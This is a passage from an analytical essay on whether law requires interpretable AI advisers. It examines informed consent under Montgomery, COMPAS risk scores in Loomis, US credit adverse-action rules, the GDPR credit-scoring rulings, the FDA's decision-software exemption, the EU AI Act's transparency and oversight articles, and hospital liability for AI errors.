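A related objection is that people need grounds for challenging a decision rather than an explanation of how the model works. Suppose the hiring system that rejected April recommends 50 of every 100 white applicants and 35 of every 100 equally qualified Black applicants. The second rate is 70% of the first, and Vredenburgh notes that American regulators treat a ratio of 80% or less as evidence of discrimination. April could use these figures without anyone examining the model's workings, whereas a full explanation of her own ranking might not reveal the disparity.

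Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. The applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. The test result was enough evidence for a lawyer to act on, but Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have known they had grounds to complain. They would also have needed to know why the employers considered the test relevant.

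This reply supports a duty to justify the criteria for a decision more than a duty to use an interpretable model. An employer could publish every weight in a personality test and still have no good reason for using it. But an employer can't justify a criterion it doesn't know about, such as April's postcode. An audit might find that the system uses the postcode, and then the employer wouldn't need an explanation of each ranking. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, are more sceptical of explanations. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer to face the trade-offs directly.

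The statistical alternative works only if the law gives statistics some weight. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a rule in force since July 2026 removed the "effects test" from the main federal regulation on credit discrimination. Under that test, a lender's policy could be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the lender intended. Loan applicants can still use other laws, but unequal refusal rates now help them less under this regulation.

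### What a doctor has to tell a patient

The leading British case on informed consent is *Montgomery* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, partly because she thought women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

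The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Medical opinion therefore no longer settles which risks a doctor must disclose, although under *McCulloch* (2023) it still helps determine which alternatives are reasonable. American states are divided between a test based on what patients would want to know and one based on what doctors normally disclose.

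This duty concerns the treatment, not how the doctor chose it. Doctors don't normally list the textbooks and colleagues they consulted, so the use of an AI adviser is probably not material in every case. It is more likely to be material if the adviser recommends departing from usual care, or if it performs badly for a group the patient belongs to. A reasonable patient might then want to know that the doctor is relying on the adviser and can't explain its recommendation.

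Telling a patient that "this test is right 90% of the time" is not enough, mainly because the sentence is ambiguous. In Berz's breast-screening example, the test finds 90% of cancers, yet a woman it flags has only about a 9% chance of having cancer. Patients need to know what their own result implies. The chest-pain doctor could tell the patient how few people rated low risk are having heart attacks, whether the system performs worse for a group the patient belongs to, and that the system had no information about how the pain felt. The doctor could also offer another blood test in a few hours. The patient could then make an informed choice without anyone following the networks' calculation.

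An AI adviser's accuracy is less useful to patients when the choice depends on their values. Suppose an adviser predicts correctly in 90% of cases which of two cancer treatments will prolong life. A patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid severe side effects needs to know that the adviser considered only survival. For a system with one defined task, the maker could state this in the documentation. A language model may weigh several goals in a way nobody specified, so the doctor would have to work out the case for each treatment independently before discussing it with the patient.

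### Loomis and the secret risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high for all three kinds of risk the tool measured. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

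Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate because COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, and the court reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers printed in it and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. But if the weights are secret, a defendant who finds a wrong answer can't show how much it changed the scores.

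The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report that contains the scores must warn them that:

- the maker has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores;
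- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS uses a national comparison sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that these warnings would not make judges appropriately sceptical, because the warnings don't indicate how serious the criticisms are, many judges can't evaluate such tools, and judges are under pressure to use them. A judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether to treat a risk score of 8 as a 7 or to ignore it. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the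 case.

The requirement for independent reasons has another weakness, which is that a judge may sincerely misjudge how much a score influenced him. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. If that is right, Loomis lost nothing by not understanding them. But people can't easily tell how much a number has influenced them. If the score did change the sentence, the independent reasons were true but incomplete, and Loomis could not contest the factor that changed it.

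Loomis's complaint supports disclosure more directly than it supports a strict interpretability requirement, because publishing the formula might be enough to let defendants test their scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have a more specific duty. When they refuse credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough, and neither is saying that the model is 90% accurate.

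The official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, says in *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender can't omit a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can just list "length of residence" or "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. Such reasons fall well short of the justification that Vredenburgh wants.

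If an applicant's score is neither a pass nor a fail and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons given must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The officer therefore can't leave out the machine's part, unlike a Wisconsin judge, who can do so by giving independent reasons.

The commentary allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 60.

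| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Debts | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Length of residence | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Income | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 70 |

The main reason for refusal is debts under the first method, where the applicant is 8 points behind, and payment history under the second, where the gap is 12 points. Even though anyone can follow this scorecard, the lender has to choose a comparison before it can name the main reason.

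A complex model may not give each factor a fixed number of points, so lenders often use Shapley values to rank the factors. One model might refuse only applicants who have both high debts and a new job, while another refuses anyone with either. As with the two troponin models, an applicant with both problems could receive the same two reasons under either model. The applicant couldn't tell from those reasons whether paying off the debts would be enough to get the loan.

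The CFPB used to address complex models directly. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* barred lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The circular also warned in a footnote that post hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate.

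The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal didn't repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency issued a new circular in May 2026 with much the same message, but this is unconfirmed.

An accurate reason may still conceal discrimination. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from January 2027 banks in the state will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them and let them correct errors. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt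 collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this is a right to explanation. An AI adviser might seem to fall outside these rules because a human makes the decision.

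The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the weights. It argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

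The Court reasoned in part that the applicant would otherwise have nobody to ask, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling makes SCHUFA, as the score's supplier, answerable to the applicant without requiring the loan officer to understand the score. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always accept an AI rating, but the case concerned only credit.

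In February 2025, the Court decided what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

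The applicant with high debts and a new job would learn from this last kind of explanation whether paying off the debts would help. A company can provide it even if the model is opaque, by changing the data and rerunning the model. The Court also held that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. In *Loomis*, by contrast, Northpointe did not have to disclose the weights to anyone, including the court.

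Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the duty to decisions that a human makes using the output of certain high-risk systems. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The listed uses include credit scoring, assisting judges and triaging emergency patients. A chest-pain adviser might therefore be covered, but most AI for reading scans would not, because it is classed as high-risk under the rules for medical devices. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right to an explanation.

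### Whether these duties demand an interpretable model

| Source of the duty | What counts as an adequate answer | Could an opaque model be used? |
|---|---|---|
| *Montgomery* | Material risks and reasonable alternatives | Yes, if testing shows the risks |
| *Loomis* | Independent reasons for the sentence | Yes, even a secret one |
| US credit law | The principal factors actually scored | Yes, if the lender can identify them accurately |
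| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, if the company can explain them intelligibly |
| Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Probably, on the same condition |

None of these rules requires an interpretable model in every case. American credit law comes closest, because it bars lenders from using a model if they can't work out the real reasons for its refusals. An interpretable model is the safest way to comply, and lenders have little reason to choose anything else when it is just as accurate, as it often is with tables of financial data.

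The person who understands the model need not be the person who decides. A lender's analysts can establish the reasons for a refusal and a loan officer can send them, much as SCHUFA has to explain scores that banks use. The duty to give reasons therefore supports requiring that someone be able to account for the advice. There is much less support for requiring the responsible person to understand it, unless that person has to answer the patient or defendant directly and has no independent reasons to offer.

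## What American and European rules now require of AI advisers

Doctors, judges and lenders may owe people reasons after making a decision. Regulators can also set conditions that the maker of an AI adviser must meet before selling it. American law exempts some medical software from regulation if health professionals can review the basis of its advice. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable users to interpret the output. That duty has not taken effect, and before it does, lawmakers may decide that it won't apply directly to medical devices.

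### The American exemption for decision software

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is, and software has to meet all four of its criteria:

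1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

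The rule on images and signals excludes all software that reads scans, however interpretable it is. A network that compared parts of a mammogram with known tumours, in the way Rudin describes for birds, would be a device, just like a black box. The FDA gives little justification beyond the wording of the statute and its many years of regulating such products.

Software can still use what a person or another device has already concluded from an image. A radiologist's written finding of a suspicious lesion counts as medical information, as does a single blood glucose result, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns.

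The criterion on medical information also limits which inputs exempt software can use. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, to support the relevance of each input. If a tool that predicts heart disease also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, the FDA will regulate it. The exemption therefore doesn't cover most models that rely on unexplained links, such as the one between pneumonia and skin cancer in Selbst's example.

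Recommendations must go to professionals, since software that advises patients remains a device. They also must not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The software may list options and even rank them.

### What counts as a basis

Most of the argument about interpretability concerns the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
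- the inputs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality of data the software needs;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, covering the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

A doctor could have nearly all of this without being able to follow the model's calculation. The FDA includes AI and machine learning among the general methods a maker might summarise, and asks for the same kind of background information whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. A neural network could therefore qualify for the exemption in principle. Makers may also satisfy the criterion in other ways, as long as the professional can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

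The FDA does want some insight into the individual recommendation. In one of its examples, software that searches clinical studies and ranks cancer drugs for a patient can be exempt because it identifies the studies that best match the patient, provides the full reports and gives the basis for the ranking. Similar software for depression is not exempt because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

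Another example that fails is a tool that suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs. But the labelling does not adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the patient's record, or whether the test data were independent of the development data. The tool also gives the doctor no information about the key variables that influenced its recommendations.

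A maker could use either an interpretable model or a post hoc explanation to identify those key variables. The FDA sets no test for how accurately such an explanation reflects the model, so a list of variables might satisfy a reviewer even if it reflected the model poorly. Makers also don't have to show that doctors catch more wrong advice when they see the basis for it; the FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. In this criterion, the FDA largely assumes premise 4, that interpretability gives usable access, even though experiments on explanations have had mixed results.

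The statute's exemption also depends on what the software is intended for, rather than on how doctors use it. An exempt adviser must be intended to leave doctors relying mainly on their own judgement. This requirement makes sense for a tool that retrieves guidelines, but less sense for one that is right much more often than its users. An adviser that doctors should usually defer to does not belong in the exempt category.

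### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA does not consider software reviewable if it supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations, when people can't adequately consider other information.

This rule depends on the decision, regardless of the model. In one of the FDA's examples, software applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The software remains a device, even though a scoring algorithm can be simple enough to work out by hand. By the same reasoning, an app that calculated the HEART score to help decide whether to discharge a patient with chest pain would probably be a device too.

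The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment was a device. The FDA still thinks such software fails the criterion on recommendations, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

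The change removes a reason to pad a list with unsuitable options, but the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that decision without new legislation. Lists are not clearly safer. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the few wrong diagnoses misled radiologists more often when they came in a list.

The FDA's examples include several close to the chest-pain adviser and the mammogram reader:

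| What the software does | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Single output, but not urgent |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Urgent |
| Uses reported ECG findings and cardiac enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks | Regulated device | Specific diagnosis, and urgent |
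| Estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Regulated device | Analyses a pattern |
| Highlights abnormalities on a scan and rates their severity | Regulated device | Analyses an image |
| Suggests more frequent mammograms on the basis of family history, past results and a genetic test | Exempt if professionals can review the basis | Uses accepted medical information |

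The Tainan system is closest to the third example. It uses a troponin result, although not an ECG, and sorts emergency patients into groups, including one for heart attack. Its makers have published much of what the FDA asks for, but it would still be a device because doctors would use it to make urgent decisions. The mammogram reader would be a device because it analyses images, even if the radiologist had plenty of time to review its reasons.

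### Review by the doctor or by the regulator

The maker of an adviser that fails the four criteria can still sell it as a medical device if it meets the FDA's requirements for that kind of device, and the four criteria do not require a device to be interpretable. American law therefore treats a professional's ability to review the advice as a substitute for regulatory oversight rather than a condition for giving advice.

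This is close to London's view that good evidence of accuracy can replace an explanation. It also weakens premise 5, that no less burdensome means would achieve what an interpretability requirement does. If independent testing protects patients well enough when a doctor uses an opaque mammogram reader, a defender of a strict requirement has to show what interpretability would add.

The exemption gives makers a reason to disclose how their software works, because it spares them the time and expense of regulation. But software that reads scans or guides urgent decisions cannot qualify, however much its maker discloses. The exemption therefore gives makers of the chest-pain adviser and the mammogram reader no reason to choose an interpretable model.

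Exempt software has a different weakness. Its maker does not have to show the FDA that it is accurate, so the professional's review may be the only independent check. If the professional misses an error, the patient may sue them. Given the evidence that people often fail to catch bad advice even with an explanation, an exemption meant to respect doctors' judgement could turn them into the liability sinks that Lawton and colleagues describe. As a safeguard, the US health secretary can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but must first give notice and allow time for comment.

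### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on makers of high-risk systems in many sectors. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as credit scoring, hiring or helping judges. Others are because they are products that need an independent safety assessment under other EU law, or help keep such products safe. Most diagnostic software falls into this second group, because EU medical device law generally requires it to be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to check products.

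Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and known circumstances that could affect its performance. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people and provide information about its data. If the system can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability.

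Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the available interpretation tools;
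- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Being aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since wrong advice lowered the scores of even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these articles require interpretable models. *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (2023), by Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, describes a debate between people who expected transparent models to replace black boxes and people who thought post hoc explanations might be enough. Panigutti and colleagues concluded that the proposed Act relied on documentation and human oversight, and neither required explainable AI nor banned black boxes.

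The final wording supports them. Article 13 refers to interpreting the output, which is different from following how the model works. A doctor can interpret "low risk" correctly by knowing how many patients with that rating are having a heart attack. Makers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every system needed that ability. Article 14 also refers to interpretation tools, which people need mainly for models they can't read directly.

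The best argument for a stricter reading comes from the purpose of oversight. If overseers must be able to notice when a system goes wrong, they may need to see its reasons when nothing else would reveal the error, as when Herbert reviews April's ranking. But this would support requiring an explanation of the ranking more than banning opaque models.

Official European technical standards may settle part of the dispute, though they are late. Under the Act, makers that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the requirements the standards cover. If the standards require clear documentation and a way to override the system, few makers will have a legal reason to do more.

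### The two advisers under European rules

Article 13 would require the maker of the chest-pain adviser to tell hospitals much of what the Tainan study reports, including which groups of patients the system performs worse for. The instructions would also have to explain what a "low risk" rating means. Article 14 would require that the doctor be able to reject the rating. Neither article would force the maker to replace the neural networks with logistic regressions.

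The maker of an AI that reads mammograms would similarly have to explain what its scores mean and where it performs worse. Marking suspicious areas would help radiologists interpret its warnings. Oversight is harder in the Swedish form of screening, where the AI also determines whether one or two radiologists read a scan. A radiologist reading alone can disagree with the AI about the scan, but may have no say in whether a colleague should read it too. The maker and the hospital would have to decide who oversees that choice.

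The AI Act requires makers of these devices both to provide for human oversight and to pass an independent assessment, whereas American law lets them choose between review by the user and review by an outside body. The Act does not exempt urgent decisions from the oversight duty, although the measures should suit the system's risks and context of use. A cancer-drug tool that was exempt in the United States would probably be a high-risk system in Europe.

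### A later start

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of either article. For the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

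European lenders and courts will therefore have to comply before most hospitals. The chest-pain adviser might be an exception, because the listed uses include triaging emergency patients. A system can be both a triage tool and a medical device. Under the regulation, the maker of such a system should follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the article on dates does not specify which of the two dates applies.

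Many systems will have even longer to comply. If a maker puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the maker significantly changes the system's design. Until then, the maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. A hospital might therefore buy an unchanged mammogram reader in 2029 that does not have to comply with Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

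The European Union also weakened a duty that supports human oversight. Organisations that make or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Hospitals that use high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that duty is one of those the EU has postponed.

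### The attempt to move medical devices

The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the high-risk duties apply directly alongside the product law. For products under Section B, Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly, but the product law is supposed to adopt similar requirements later.

Medical Device Network reports that on 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices and laboratory tests to Section B. The attempt failed in negotiations with the member states. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the deal reached on 7 May exempted industrial AI but not medical devices, after sustained pressure from Germany for the industrial exemption. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices must still meet the high-risk requirements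 as well as device law. Only machinery moved to Section B in the final text.

MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, argues that the two sets of rules duplicate each other. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after the product goes on sale, so a separate assessment of the AI would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". The association also argues that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device and that moving the AI duties into device law would not reduce oversight. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* adds that complying with both laws would complicate regulation and delay market access.

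The European Commission reports that the EU has already had to extend the deadlines for certifying older devices, partly because limited capacity at the notified bodies threatened to cause shortages.

By contrast, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that the plan Parliament was considering in March would have kept medical AI's "high-risk" label but removed the meaningful duties that go with it. The group did not think that copying the requirements into device law would close the gap. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) supports part of this argument. It notes that device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so both laws should apply together.

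The claim about duplication is strongest for clinical testing and weakest for Articles 13 and 14, because device law does not explicitly cover AI-specific matters such as awareness of automation bias. MedTech Europe's reference to a separate assessment is also overstated. Under the amended Act, makers follow the assessment procedure in device law, and the AI requirements form part of it. They face additional requirements and paperwork, but not necessarily a second assessment.

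The European Union also adopted a compromise that requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives protection equal to or better than the AI Act's, so that makers don't have to meet the matching duty in the Act. This could limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to some medical devices, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

### The pending device reform

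On 16 December 2025, the Commission separately proposed simplifying the regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests, which could still achieve what Parliament failed to get in May. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warns that the proposal may exempt these products from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, expects it to effectively move those requirements into an annex of the device regulations.

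Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports.

The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing, just as MedTech Europe's members save money when there is less of it. A reform that dropped the independent assessment for some software would also remove that software from the AI Act's high-risk category, because a product-based AI system is high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment.

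If the reform takes effect in its proposed form before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 will never apply directly to the mammogram reader. The requirements that device law adopts instead will determine what its maker must tell radiologists and how far they must be able to oversee it. The chest-pain adviser might still come under the AI Act as a triage tool.

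## Narrower requirements and other ways to protect the responsible person

Neither American nor European law has a general requirement that AI advisers be interpretable. Premise 5 is that the benefits of such a requirement would outweigh its burdens, partly because no less burdensome measure would protect the responsible person as well. At least two kinds of measure would be less burdensome. Legislators could require better information about what an adviser can do and how often it fails, or they could make someone other than the doctor pay for its errors.

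### Error rates for patients like this one

Under London's proposal to restrict AI advisers to validated tasks, the chest-pain doctor would know when to ignore the adviser altogether. For the validated tasks, the doctor also needs to know how often the adviser is wrong about similar patients, which an overall average can hide. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 patients rated low risk are having heart attacks, one among 900 patients with healthy kidneys and the other among 100 with poor kidney function. The risk is then about 0.1% in the first group and 1% in the second. A doctor who knows the 1% figure has a reason to keep a patient with kidney disease in hospital, even without understanding how the networks work.

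Figures for small groups can mislead, however. If a study included only 50 low-risk patients with kidney disease and none had a heart attack, the maker could truthfully report no errors. Even if the true risk were 6%, about one in twenty studies of that size would find no heart attacks (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). Makers should therefore have to state how many patients each rate is based on.

Error rates also differ between hospitals. Price points out in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* that the leading hospitals where developers tend to build medical AI have experienced staff and are the most likely to collect good data. A system that works well there may do worse in a small rural hospital. The informatics researcher Dean Sittig, whom Kusterbeck interviewed for a trade publication, recommends that a hospital committee review AI tools much as a pharmacy committee reviews medicines. He adds that locally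 measured error rates would help the hospital in court.

They could also help the doctor, since mock jurors tended to be more lenient when they knew the error rates. But a hospital that measured a high error rate and kept using the system would have created evidence against itself. Small hospitals would also struggle to collect enough cases. Even the Tainan test, with thousands of visits, included only 203 heart attacks.

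### Confidence and abstention

An adviser can also state how confident it is about each patient. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the disease occurs, so that about 2% of the patients it gives a 2% risk turn out to have the disease. Calibration alone is not enough. About 4.6% of the patients in the Tainan test were having heart attacks, so a system that gave every patient a 4.6% risk would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which patients were having one.

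If a system's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, it can abstain from the hard ones. Suppose an adviser rates 1,000 patients as being at low risk of a heart attack, but 10 of them are having one. If it instead gives no rating for the 100 patients it is least sure about, and these include 6 of the 10, its error rate falls from 1% to about 0.4% among the 900 it still rates. The doctor can then concentrate on the 100 unrated patients.

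Berz's suggestion to refer cases automatically to a human when confidence is low works this way. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a system that learns when to use an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave the case to clinicians. On past data from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading by humans without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. It did so by letting the AI decide the cases not referred to clinicians, which goes further than giving advice.

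Abstention does not prevent confident mistakes. In the example, 4 patients having heart attacks still receive a low-risk rating, and the doctor has less reason than before to doubt that rating. Caution also uses up beds, as with the Tainan system's more cautious setting, which raised many more false alarms. A maker could improve its system's advertised accuracy by having it abstain from every difficult case, so a rule would have to make the maker report how often the system abstains as well as how often it is wrong.

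### Evidence to check and records to keep

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can verify them. If so, an adviser could link each claim to evidence instead of describing its own reasoning. A language model that recommends a drug might link to the exact passage in a guideline and to the test result that makes the guideline relevant. The doctor can check both, but checking them won't reveal any contrary studies the model left out.

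Records can't prevent an injury, but they protect the doctor afterward. They let an expert rerun the case, and they can show that the doctor received a confident reassurance with no warning. They might also show that the doctor looked at the screen for four seconds, so they protect careful doctors better than careless ones, which is reasonable.

### Making hospitals pay

Under enterprise liability, an organisation pays for injuries that arise from its work, so patients don't have to pursue individual staff. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them. One reason is that an AI system's performance varies a lot from place to place. A hospital can test a system on its own patients and adapt how staff use it, which an individual doctor can't do.

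A hospital has more financial reason to run a local test if it pays for the injuries the test could prevent. Suppose the test costs €50,000 and has a 50% chance of preventing an injury that would cost €300,000. It prevents €150,000 in injury costs on average, so a hospital that pays those costs gains an average of €100,000 by running it. If the doctor's insurer pays them instead, the hospital spends €50,000 and saves nothing.

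English hospitals are already close to this position because an NHS trust can't delegate its duty to patients. The change would be greater in the United States, where many hospital doctors are independent contractors and hospitals are often not liable for these doctors' mistakes.

Hospitals may know little more about an opaque product than their doctors do. Price and Cohen accept this objection, and would shift liability to developers who withhold the information hospitals need to monitor and adapt a system. Their proposal covers only injuries caused by negligence, so patients harmed by the undetectable errors Selbst describes, which nobody was careless to miss, would still go uncompensated. A hospital that pays for mistakes may also order its doctors to follow the system, which would reduce their control over decisions that a professional regulator could still blame them for.

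Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) advises hospitals to use licensing contracts to make developers bear a fair share of liability, and to negotiate away disclaimers that shift it to users. A large hospital with valuable patient data can probably negotiate such terms more easily than a small clinic.

Schweikart (2021) lists common enterprise liability as one way the law might develop. A court would treat the doctor, the hospital and the AI's maker as one enterprise, so the patient would not have to prove which of them caused the injury. That would help patients more than doctors, who might still have to pay part of the damages.

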